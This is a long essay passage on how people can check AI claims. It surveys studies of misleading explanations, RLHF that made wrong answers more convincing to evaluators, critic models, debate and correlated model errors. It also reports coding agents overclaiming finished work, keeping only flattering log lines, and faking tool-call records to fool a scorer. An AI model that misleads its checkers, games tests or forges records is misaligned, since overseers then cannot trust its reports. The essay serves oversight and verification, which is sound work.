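An AI can give a justification, meaning its own explanation or argument, for almost any claim, including a false one. A justification helps a checker if it leads them to evidence they can examine for themselves. If it persuades them without leading them to such evidence, they may check less well than they would have without it.

An AI's explanations can help people check a claim or mislead them. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT argue for and against the claim that Joe Torre managed the New York Yankees to four World Series titles and ranks third in major-league history with 2,326 wins as a manager. Everything in the claim is true except the ranking, which should be fifth. The argument for the claim gave the years Torre spent with the Yankees and repeated that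 he ranked third. The argument against it accepted the titles and wins but ranked him fifth. Both arguments cited Wikipedia, and the argument for the claim misled some readers.

ChatGPT wrote both arguments, so neither is independent evidence. But the second shows which one detail is in dispute, and a reader can settle it with a table of managers' wins. The years with the Yankees make the first argument sound well researched but are irrelevant to the ranking.

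### What happened when fact-checkers read explanations?

Si and colleagues recruited 80 people online, divided them into five groups and gave each person 20 claims to judge true or false. Other people had used Wikipedia to write the claims, aiming to fool readers. Participants who saw only the claims got 59% right. A second group also saw ten paragraphs that a search system had retrieved from Wikipedia. A third group saw ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation based on the same paragraphs.

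The two aids worked about equally well on average. Participants got 73% right with the paragraphs and 74% with the explanations, but they needed two and a half minutes per claim with the paragraphs and only one with the explanations. (The paragraphs came to nearly 1,900 words per claim, so people must have skimmed them. For almost a fifth of the claims, they also lacked some of the evidence needed.)

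ChatGPT's verdicts were right for 78% of the claims, so people who read its explanations did slightly worse than they would have by copying every verdict. The averages also don't show how differently the aids performed when ChatGPT was wrong. The table shows the share of claims each group judged correctly, split by whether ChatGPT's verdict was right.

| What participants saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
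|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| The explanation and the paragraphs | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People who read a wrong explanation gave the wrong answer 65% of the time, more often than people who had no evidence. Readers spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they probably weren't examining the wrong ones more closely. Those who recognized that an explanation was wrong most often noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT rejected the claim that the judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then confirmed both facts. A model that writes more consistently will give readers fewer such clues, even if its verdicts are no more accurate.

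Giving people the paragraphs as well as the explanation did not solve the problem. ChatGPT's explanations now cited the paragraphs, and participants took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they seem to have read both. Yet when ChatGPT was wrong, they judged 43% of claims correctly, compared with 54% for people who had the paragraphs alone. With 16 people in each group, this gap may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the explanation helped when it was wrong.

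Whether explanations are worth having depends on how often the AI is right and how much harm its errors do. If people reacted to every model as they did to ChatGPT, explanations would give better overall accuracy than paragraphs whenever the model was right more than about 70% of the time. But overall accuracy treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose, using the earlier invented prices, that half of an AI's findings are true, checking one against original sources costs $400, and reading the AI's explanation instead costs $160. At the error rates in the table, explanations would save $240 of time per finding and gain another $200 because checkers would reject fewer true findings. But checkers would also accept 19 more of every 100 false findings. Explanations would therefore be the better aid only if accepting a false finding did less than about $4,600 of harm.

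### When does an explanation let someone verify the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. In its main example, an AI reports that there is a way through a maze and draws the path. Anyone can trace the path to see whether it crosses a wall, while finding it themselves might have taken much longer. This check can confirm the AI's claim but not refute it, because the maze may have another way through even if the drawn path is bad. The check also fails if the question changes slightly. If the AI has to pick the nearest of three exits, a path to one of them doesn't show how far away the other two are.

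Whether an explanation helps depends less on its form than on whether the reader can use it to check the claim. Suppose an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace. The reader can verify the answer by reading that sentence. Now suppose an AI classes a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The review does contain that praise, but it ends by calling the film terrible. The reader can find that out only by reading the rest of the review, which the AI was supposed to make unnecessary.

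Even a poor AI can help if people can verify its answers perfectly. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, a person sorts images correctly 80% of the time and gets suggestions from an AI that is right only 10% of the time. The person accepts the suggestions that prove correct and sorts the other images alone. Their accuracy rises to 10% plus 80% of the remaining 90%, or 82%. Someone who is right 50% of the time alone would reach 55%. These figures don't account for the effort of checking, and each person would have to check ten suggestions, on average, to find one good one.

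Fok and Weld also collected 29 earlier comparisons of people deciding with and without AI explanations, on tasks that ranged from predicting apartment prices to answering trivia questions. They checked whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone. They judged that the explanations allowed verification in five of the comparisons, and all five showed a gain. Of the other 24 comparisons, 21 showed no gain. The remaining three did, but people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its stated confidence.

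Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and they did so for studies whose results were already published. This clean split is therefore weaker evidence than a successful prediction about new experiments would be.

The fact-checking experiment suggests a limit to the theory, which is that an explanation that makes checking possible helps only people who then check. Participants who had both the explanation and the paragraphs could often have verified ChatGPT's verdict, but when it was wrong they still accepted it more than half the time.

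On this view, as with the factors of 8,633, it doesn't matter how the AI actually reached its answer. An accurate account of its reasoning can be useless for checking if, for instance, it consists of thousands of numerical weights. Fok and Weld accept that a true account may help people to improve an AI or to learn how it tends to behave over time. But someone checking a single answer needs the path more than an account of how the AI found it.

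### Can training make wrong answers more convincing?

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developers train the first model to give answers that the second predicts people will rate highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this teaches a model to convince people that its wrong answers are right.

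One model answered multiple-choice questions about long stories and defended its choices. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had a copy of the story and three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. A second model wrote short programs. Ten students who had used the programming language had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests.

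After the models were trained, evaluators approved their work more often, but the work was hardly any more accurate. Among wrong answers about stories, the share that evaluators approved rose from 41% to 65% with one scoring model and from 47% to 70% with another. For incorrect programs, it rose from 30% to 48%.

In one answer about academic publishing, the trained model invented statistics, and an evaluator replied, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." The model's arguments also contradicted themselves less often than before training. Its wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, whereas wrong programs from before training usually failed the first. During training, Wen and colleagues had rewarded each program for passing the two simplest tests available, which resembled the tests evaluators tended to write. A checker's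 own tests can therefore also mislead if the AI was trained to pass similar ones.

A later examination of the code has weakened the main conclusion. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training software had cut the stories so short that, for 86% to 88% of the questions, the model didn't have enough text to work out the answer. The scoring model wasn't given the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check whether the argument was correct.

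Chandna and colleagues re-ran one of the two story experiments with the full text, a newer model and some smaller changes. Training now raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72%, and there was no longer any sign that its score was rising at the expense of accuracy. When they cut the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, and the original pattern of rising score and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text alone therefore does not explain the original result.

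They did not repeat the human evaluation or re-run the programming experiment, where about a third of the problems were also missing some of their text. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, because people who rate answers don't have time to read everything. That may be true of some rating work, but Wen and colleagues' paper didn't mention it.

The evaluators' errors are real however the model came to write so persuasively. People with the story in front of them approved up to 70% of the wrong answers. The experiment is much weaker evidence that ordinary training produces such a model. It may instead show what happens when a model can't find the right answer and the judge can't recognise it, leaving only persuasion to reward.

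### CriticGPT, a model that looks for other models' mistakes

OpenAI tried to improve the checkers instead. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticize computer code. Each criticism quotes a piece of the code and comments on it, so the reader at least knows where to look.

To find out what the critic missed, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The contractors also had to confirm that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find. Contractors from the same pool then compared criticisms from different sources without knowing who or what had written them.

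Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, the language of the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers caught fewer bugs mainly because they made fewer comments, and then because they lacked some specialist knowledge and the bugs were difficult. When ChatGPT had produced the bugs itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's criticism to a human reviewer's 63% of the time.

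Models also seem to find faults better when they have to describe them than when they only give a verdict. The team trained separate models to judge only whether someone had tampered with a program. In the 10% of cases where the best of these models was most confidently wrong, the critics still described the inserted bug about 54% of the time.

The AI critics invented bugs and complained about trivia much more often than people did, though CriticGPT did so less than ChatGPT. Longer criticisms caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones. McAleese and colleagues could control the length, but they did not know which balance between real and false bugs was best.

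One of the published examples contains both kinds of comment. ChatGPT had written a function that was supposed to open files only in a folder called "/safedir". The function checked whether the file's address began with those characters. CriticGPT wrote that an attacker could use a folder with a similar name. A reader can test this in seconds, because "/safedir2/notes" also begins with "/safedir" and would get through. CriticGPT also wrote that opening the file in read-only mode ignored "potential use-cases" and could create unspecified vulnerabilities. That comment describes no specific failure that a reader could test. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the critic overstated the severity of some of its points.

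People who worked with CriticGPT started from its criticism and edited it. Their reviews were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own, and considerably more comprehensive than those of people working alone. They also contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's reviews, though more than those of unaided people. The reviewers often deleted one of CriticGPT's comments but seldom added their own, so they made the reviews more accurate, while CriticGPT found nearly all the problems. If CriticGPT had missed a serious bug, the person editing its review would probably not have added it.

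A further test used answers that one contractor had already rated "flawless" for ChatGPT's training, most of which contained no code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem in one of these answers, a second person who read the criticism lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. In a separate check without the critic, second reviewers did so in only 6% of cases. The difference may overstate how much the critic helped, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, and its criticism may have persuaded some reviewers of faults that weren't serious.

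In the one experiment with an independent standard of truth, McAleese and colleagues showed contractors two solutions to each hard programming-contest problem, one of which passed the official tests. The contractors had 20 minutes to choose the correct one and couldn't run the code. Criticisms from an early version of the critic gave them no significant help, apparently because it couldn't find the bugs either. The researchers expect that better critics could help, and critics have surely improved since 2024. Still, the result is a reason not to judge critics by how much reviewers like their comments.

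### Programmers with a proof checker

When software can check whether an answer is right, a persuasive explanation should do little harm. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (Huang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to this. Volunteers had up to two hours to repair nine faulty programs in the language Eiffel. The programs came with formal statements of what they should do, and a tool called AutoProof tried to prove that each repaired program met its statement. Ten participants could consult GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, while the other fifteen had no AI.

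The group without AI solved more of the tasks and submitted fewer incorrect repairs. The AI seemed to save some time on easier tasks, such as fixing a function that should return the absolute value of a number but failed for negative ones. No one using it solved the hardest task, a search for the first occurrence of a value in a sorted list.

Screen recordings suggest why the proof checker wasn't enough. Participants would repeatedly try the AI's repair, see AutoProof reject it and ask for another, without understanding what was wrong. Huang and colleagues call this a "hallucination loop". AutoProof detected the failed repairs, but only after participants had spent time on them. In another session, the AI's answer included the right repair among several irrelevant ones and didn't indicate which was most promising. The participant tried them one by one and gave up before reaching the right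 one.

Experienced programmers sent the AI about 5 requests on average, while the others sent about 25. People new to programming who had AI did clearly better than those who didn't. Experienced programmers without AI did slightly better than those with it, though people who knew Eiffel well also seemed to benefit from AI. The most successful users gave the AI both the code and AutoProof's output, then judged each suggestion before adapting it.

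Huang and colleagues rightly decline to draw statistical conclusions from 25 people. Four volunteers, all from the AI group, did not turn up, and the researchers had not balanced the groups for skill. The model was also far weaker than current models, which would probably repair most of the nine programs without help. The experiment is more useful for describing how people get stuck than for judging AI debugging, since people using a stronger model would still get stuck on harder problems.

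### Can a second AI expose the first one's errors?

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to use one AI's arguments to check another's. Two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides who won. Each AI has a reason to point out the other's false statements, so the judge doesn't have to find them unaided. The hope is that lies will be harder to defend than the truth against an equally capable opponent.

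Some evidence suggests that an AI's explanations can help people check its claims. McAleese and colleagues cite experiments from early 2024 in which models debated about stories the judges had not read. The judges tended to be more accurate when the models were more persuasive. This is encouraging, because more persuasive models might have misled the judges more. But McAleese and colleagues call this a toy setting, and they built CriticGPT partly to try such methods on realistic work.

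The main objection to debate is that a judge who can't verify the arguments may reward the better arguer. One group in the fact-checking experiment saw ChatGPT's arguments for both sides, which resembles a one-round debate. They were right more often than people who saw one explanation when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong (56% against 35%), but less often when it was right (73% against 87%). Because ChatGPT was usually right, their overall accuracy works out at about 69%, worse than with one explanation and no better than with the Wikipedia paragraphs.

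The participants' accounts fit the objection. In about 42% of the answers that Si and colleagues analysed, people had compared how convincing the two sides were. In another 27%, the two sides agreed, sometimes because ChatGPT declined to argue for the answer it had been assigned. This experiment doesn't refute the idea, because a real debate would allow replies and the debaters could be much better than the ChatGPT of 2023. But it suggests that replies need to lead the judge to something they can look up, such as Torre's place in the table.

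### What should a checker ask for?

The most useful thing to ask for is an exact pointer, such as a line of code, a page number or an input that should fail. CriticGPT's raters agreed much more about whether a criticism identified a particular known bug than about whether it contained trivial complaints. An exact pointer also limits the time a false claim can waste, because the checker can reject the claim as soon as they see that the line is harmless.

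Short steps help for a similar reason. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, one wrong program that the model wrote before training had a separate small function for the central check, and evaluators easily found the mistake there. The trained model put everything into nested loops, so evaluators resorted to running a few tests, which the program passed. Huang and colleagues advise programmers to ask for a list of changes from the previous version instead of a whole new program. Programmers can then accept or reject one change at a time.

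The evidence should come from a source that the AI didn't write, and the checker should open that source themselves. A quotation in an AI's answer isn't independent evidence until someone finds it in the original. Even then it may mislead, because the models that Wen and colleagues studied also picked out real passages that seemed to support wrong answers. Reading the paragraphs before and after a quotation takes little time and would catch many of these cases.

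People should form their own judgement before they read the AI's argument, when they have time. Fok and Weld cite several experiments in which people who saw an explanation first kept their judgements too close to it. Forming a judgement first takes extra time and effort, which is probably not worthwhile for a large number of minor findings. A maintainer could do it only for the findings where a false acceptance would do the most harm. They could start by reading only the location of the supposed fault, write down what they think the code does there, and then read the AI's explanation.

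## When do agreeing answers count as corroboration?

Matching answers corroborate an AI's claim only if they would have been unlikely to match had the claim been false. Someone who doubts the claim may feel surer when the same AI repeats it in a new conversation, or when another company's AI agrees, but this condition applies in both cases.

### Three answers, or one answer three times?

Suppose a suspected flaw has a 10% chance of being real, and an AI asked whether it is real answers yes 80% of the time when it is and 20% of the time when it isn't. A yes is then four times as likely if the flaw is real. A 10% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 9 (one chance that the flaw is real for every nine that it isn't), and each independent yes multiplies those odds by four.

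| Number of yes answers | Odds if the answers are independent | Chance that the flaw is real | Chance if the later answers are copies of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 9 | 31% | 31% |
| 2 | 16 to 9 | 64% | 31% |
| 3 | 64 to 9 | 88% | 31% |

The multiplication works only if the answers are independent given the truth. Once we fix whether the flaw is real, knowing one AI's answer must not help us predict the next AI's answer. Good sources will often agree because they are responding to the same fact, so we need to know whether they also agree when they are wrong.

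Most real cases fall between full independence and copying. Suppose 10% of the suspected flaws that aren't real involve code that fools every AI, perhaps because a safe function looks dangerous. In the other false cases, each AI is separately fooled one time in nine. Each AI alone still says yes to 20% of the false cases. But all three now say yes in about 10% of the false cases, compared with 51% of the true ones, so three yeses raise the chance that a flaw is real from 10% to only 36%.

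Asking more AIs can't fix this. In 10% of the cases where the flaw isn't real, every AI says yes, so unanimous agreement is at most ten times as likely when the flaw is real as when it isn't. The chance that the flaw is real therefore can't rise above 53%, even if a thousand AIs agree. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) calls the probability that all the models give the same wrong answer the "shared-error floor", because no measure of agreement can detect those errors.

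### What philosophers learned from witnesses

Agreement between independent witnesses can make a story very likely even if nobody would have believed any one of them alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* quotes the philosopher C. I. Lewis's 1946 discussion of "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story". A false witness could tell any of a great many stories, so two who each invent one will rarely pick the same one. Lewis compared such a coincidence to drawing the one white marble from a very large number of marbles several times in a row.

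Lewis's argument is a reason to ask for specific answers. Suppose two AIs each identify the faulty function in a program half the time, and otherwise pick one of 100 other functions at random. If they name the same function, they are right 99% of the time. If they are asked only whether a flaw exists, two wrong answers always match, so AIs that are each right half the time are still right only half the time when they agree. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) applies similar reasoning to open-ended problems. When wrong answers are spread over many possibilities, the right answer can be the most common one even if fewer than half of the attempts reach it.

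Lewis thought each witness needed some credibility, but Laurence BonJour argued in 1985 that independence was enough. Later proofs, including one by Erik Olsson, supported Lewis under the usual definition of independence. If a witness is equally likely to tell a story whether or not it is true, their report multiplies the odds that the story is true by one, so any number of such reports leaves the odds unchanged.

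A story whose parts fit together better is not always more likely to be true, other things being equal. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, and separately Olsson, proved that no general measure of fit guarantees this link, even when the sources are independent and somewhat credible. In a simple example of the difficulty, two witnesses name the same culprit from a list of equally likely suspects. Each witness either knows who did it or names someone at random, and the table gives the chance that they are right.

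| Number of suspects | Each witness has a 20% chance of knowing | Each witness has a 50% chance of knowing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69% | 90% |
| 10 | 58% | 93% |
| 100 | 87% | 99% |

Agreement on one suspect out of ten is more striking than agreement on one out of two. But with the less reliable witnesses, the accusation is less likely to be true when there are ten suspects, because it was less likely to begin with. With the more reliable witnesses, the order reverses, and the accusation is more likely to be true when there are ten. Bovens and Hartmann found that a similar reversal can occur between two sets of three claims, even if both sets start out equally likely. So a checker can't rank stories by how well their claims fit together without some idea of how reliable the sources are.

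### Programs that failed together

Engineers once hoped to get reliable software by having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions and accepting the majority's output. This method, called N-version programming, works best when the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do.

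Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million random inputs, and 23 of the programs were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, while independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

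Some of the shared mistakes came from the geometry. To decide whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one student checked whether the angle between them was zero and forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. The problem made this mistake easy to make without copying, so keeping sources apart doesn't make them independent.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. They used the original specification and kept 48 programs that passed an initial test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, whereas about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. Ron and colleagues traced many of these failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

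Majority voting still reduced failures in this experiment, though by less than a calculation assuming independence would suggest. A single program failed on an average of 387 inputs, while a group of three, using the majority's answer, failed on 131.

### Do AI systems make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models from different companies.

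If the two AIs looking for a faulty function picked the same wrong function in 60% of the cases where both were wrong, they would be right in only 63% of the cases where they agreed, instead of 99%.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models' answers are after adjusting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Suppose two models each get 70% of four-option questions right. If they were independent, both would be right on 49% of the questions and would pick the same wrong option on 3%, so they would agree on 52%. If they actually agree on 76%, which is halfway between 52% and 100%, the measure is 0.5. The full version also uses the probability each model gives to every option. Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that this similarity rose with accuracy, even between models from different developers.

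Later studies use the correlation to calculate an effective number of sources. If the errors of *n* sources have an average correlation of ρ, the sources carry about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested AI judges, models that decide which of two answers is better. The errors of ten judges built from five small models had an average correlation of 0.21, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. For three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the correlation was 0.56, making them equivalent to about 1.4.

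The best models may share fewer mistakes than these studies suggest. The studies count an answer as wrong when it differs from the answer key, and answer keys contain errors. If a key is wrong, every model that answers correctly appears to make the same mistake. Hossain and colleagues randomly changed up to 10% of the labels for the small models and the correlation barely changed, but those models were wrong more than a third of the time. The leading models were wrong about 8% of the time, so a few wrong labels in every hundred could account for many of their apparent shared mistakes.

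Other tasks give similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but nobody could have told from the votes alone which model to believe.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Part of the models' correlation probably comes from the events rather than the models, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The human figures come from earlier research, so the comparison is rough.

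### Which way of asking again helps most?

The table lists some ways to get a second answer and what could still make two false answers match.

| Way of asking | What could make false answers match |
|---|---|
| The same AI in the same conversation | It can read its first answer and repeat it |
| The same AI in a new conversation | The same gaps in its knowledge, or the same reason to lie |
| An AI from another company | Similar training, or a question that invites one mistake |
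| Different questions whose answers must fit together | A false story that the AI has worked out in detail |

Asking the same model repeatedly mostly shows how stable its answer is. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of about 0.91, so 30 answers were worth only about 1.1 independent ones, while 30 answers from different models were worth about 1.65. Repetition can still expose a random error, because if the answers differ, at least one is wrong.

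*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compares how well a model in a fresh conversation and a different model find planted errors in code and documents. Two fresh-conversation reviews together found 42.7% of the errors, while one fresh-conversation review and one review by a different model together found 56.7%. Fresh-conversation reviews did better on code, and reviews by a different model did better on documents.

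The extra errors suggest that a second model has somewhat different blind spots. But the experiment couldn't separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a better one. The documents were in Korean, and the scoring may have given too little credit to reviews in English, many of which came from the fresh conversations.

Low correlation is not enough to make a second source useful. Hossain and colleagues found that the leading models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the small models. Adding five small judges to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. Yet the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, less often than that of the three leading models alone (93.3%). The five small judges were right only 66% of the time. (A coin toss is perfectly independent of every AI and corroborates nothing.)

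Asking one AI to judge another's answer raises a further problem. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without a key. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher its marks tended to be, even after allowing for its accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model had done better on the same questions in multiple-choice form (51% against 41%). If two models share a misconception, the second may well approve the first's mistake. (Setting the second AI to argue against the first, as in debate, gives it a reason to look for mistakes but doesn't remove misconceptions they share.)

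Nearly all of this evidence is about mistakes, and lies could be more closely correlated. If an AI has a reason to hide a flaw, another copy of it will probably have the same reason. A model from another company may not, unless the request gives it one. Models from several companies lied when Ren and colleagues asked them questions that applied pressure, so a checker who wants a second opinion should leave out any wording that favours a particular answer.

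### Can questions about the details catch a liar?

Challenging an AI directly does little to expose a lie, because the AI can repeat the lie without inventing anything new. In *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023), researchers got GPT-3.5 to lie and then asked follow-up questions such as "Are you sure about that?" Its answers stayed consistent with the lie more than 80% of the time.

Invented answers are harder to keep consistent when the questions are different but linked. Suppose an AI says that it ran a program's tests before delivering its work. The checker can make several copies of the conversation and ask a different question in each, such as how many tests there were, how long they took, which was slowest and which failed at first. An AI that ran the tests can read the answers from its record of the session, but one that didn't has to invent them separately in each copy, and they may conflict.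 For example, it might report 40 tests in one copy and name "test 57" as the slowest in another.

Suppose, in an invented example, that a checker asks an AI five separate questions about its claim, and that each answer fits the rest of the story 95% of the time if the AI is honest and 50% of the time if it is lying. All five answers would fit 77% of the time for an honest AI but only 3% of the time for a liar. An honest AI is therefore about 25 times more likely than a liar to pass, so passing would raise a 10% chance that the claim is true to 73%. If the checker instead asks "Are you sure?" five times, and an honest AI stands by its claim 95% of the time and a liar 90%, five assurances would raise the chance only to 13%. Both calculations assume that a liar's success on one question doesn't make it more likely to succeed on the next.

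AI systems can also ask the linked questions. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) describes a system that breaks a model's explanation into small statements, writes yes-or-no questions about them, and predicts how the model should answer if it is consistent with its explanation. In *LM vs LM* (2023), one model questions another about a claim, asking six or seven questions on average. In about half of the examinations, some questions reworded earlier ones, which probably tested the claim less than questions about its consequences.

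A capable liar could keep its answers consistent by deciding on the number of tests, their names and their times before anyone asks. Every copy of the conversation would then contain the same false record. Even without preparation, copies of one model may invent the same details because their errors are strongly correlated. The AI could also lie about one fact and tell the truth about everything else, or say that it doesn't remember.

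Sincere mistakes can be consistent too. *LM vs LM* suggests that some examinations missed errors because the model held many false beliefs that supported one another. An honest AI may also contradict itself by misreading its record, so a contradiction proves that at least one of its claims is false, but not that it lied. Linked questions are most useful when the checker can look up the answers, because a record can show that an answer is false even if it fits the AI's other answers.

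### When several people report the same bug

The duplicate reports that software maintainers complain about can look like agreement. In *Significant raise of reports*, Willy Tarreau (wtarreau, 2026) wrote in March that the Linux kernel's security list was receiving between five and ten reports a day, up from two or three a week about two years earlier. He said that most of the recent reports were correct and that duplicates were arriving daily, which had never happened before.

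Another kernel maintainer, Greg Kroah-Hartman (posting as greg k-h, 2026), described different groups reporting the same issue within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Stenberg wrote on daniel.haxx.se that curl's duplicate reports were so alike in their details that he took them as evidence of AI use.

Three strangers' reports of the same flaw are close to one answer repeated three times if all three ran similar tools on the same code and passed on the output. With the figures from the first table, the flaw would then have a 31% chance of being real, not the 88% that three independent reports would give. At the invented prices used earlier, it would be worth checking in either case. But a maintainer could reasonably mistake the agreement for confirmation, and might then skip the test and install a patch for a flaw that probably doesn't exist.

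Tarreau's duplicates don't show that agreement made the reports reliable. Most reports on the list were correct by then, so most duplicates would have been correct too. A tool that regularly misreads a safe function will produce duplicate false reports just as readily. For example, Mythos reported three shortcomings that curl's documentation already described, and a second person using Mythos might well have reported the same three.

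Duplicates do give a maintainer a reason to test a report first, because if the flaw is real, attackers could probably find it with the same tools.

To judge whether the flaw is real, the maintainer should count how many different methods people used to find it, not how many people reported it. If two people gave the same model the same code, the second report adds little to the first. The evidence is much better if an AI reports the flaw after reading the code and a fuzzer also crashes the program at the same place, because whatever might have misled the AI is unlikely to have caused the crash.

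## How much can spot-checks against records establish?

An AI's work usually leaves traces that a checker can compare with the AI's report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent (an AI system that edits files and runs commands by itself) working on a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a shared program. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". The tests and the upload were real, but the upload went to the wrong copy of the project. The user noticed because the pull request still showed the old conflicts.

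People rarely have time to compare every checkable AI claim with a record. A spot-check uses a sample of claims to judge the rest, and its value depends on how good the records are and how the checker picks the sample.

### Which record settles which claim?

| Claim | Record that can test it | What the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "The tests pass" | The full output of the test run | Whether the tests cover what the user needs |
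| "I read every file" | A log of the text that reached the model | Whether the reading affected the answer |
| "The fix is in the pull request" | The version history | Whether the fix works |
| "The new version is running" | The server's record of which version is live | Whether that version behaves properly |
| "A court held this in an earlier case" | The opinion, in a court database | Whether a later decision overturned it |

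An accurate record can still be about the wrong thing. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent uploaded a fix and reported that the service was "deployed and healthy". The health check had passed, but it was for the previous version, and the fix wasn't running yet. A different agent tested a plugin against a stand-in for the real program and said it should start normally, but it hung the next time the user tried it.

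Yang and colleagues sorted 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after users challenged them. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved, while only 13% misreported an action, a quantity or the result of a check. Someone who only looked in the log to see whether a command had run would therefore have missed most of the problems. (Falsehoods that users never noticed may be of other kinds.)

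### Could the AI have written the record?

In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. When their opponents and the judge questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, ChatGPT had made up the copies too. They looked like records but were more testimony from the same source. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

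Coding agents can edit much of the evidence about their own work. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), which compares four agents, they edited test files in 445 of 504 steps. This was expected because the task asked for new tests. A search for signs of tampering found no test that an agent had marked to be skipped. But an agent's own tests may check very little. The study relied on hidden tests to identify false claims of completion.

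A genuine log can be misleading if the AI chose what went into it. One agent in Yang and colleagues' collection ran a tool that looks for errors in code, kept only the lines of output containing the word "Checked", and reported "All clean". The line it kept showed only that the tool had run, and a later run found a formatting error.

Some agents have forged records. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) cites an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR, which found that the agents expected a scorer to inspect their transcripts and tried ways to tamper with the transcripts. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls, the entries that record an agent's use of other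 software.

A log is safest when the software running the agent writes it in full to storage the agent can't reach. Mozilla's system for testing Firefox bugs works this way. Version history needs similar protection, because anyone with enough access to a project can rewrite it.

An agent's own summary of its work doesn't count as a record, even if it is in a file called "progress log". This matters when a second AI does the checking. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay based on one researcher's experience, describes write-ups that convinced AI reviewers of achievements that weren't real, occasionally even when the reviewer was told to look for that exact kind of cheating.

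### Invented citations in court filings

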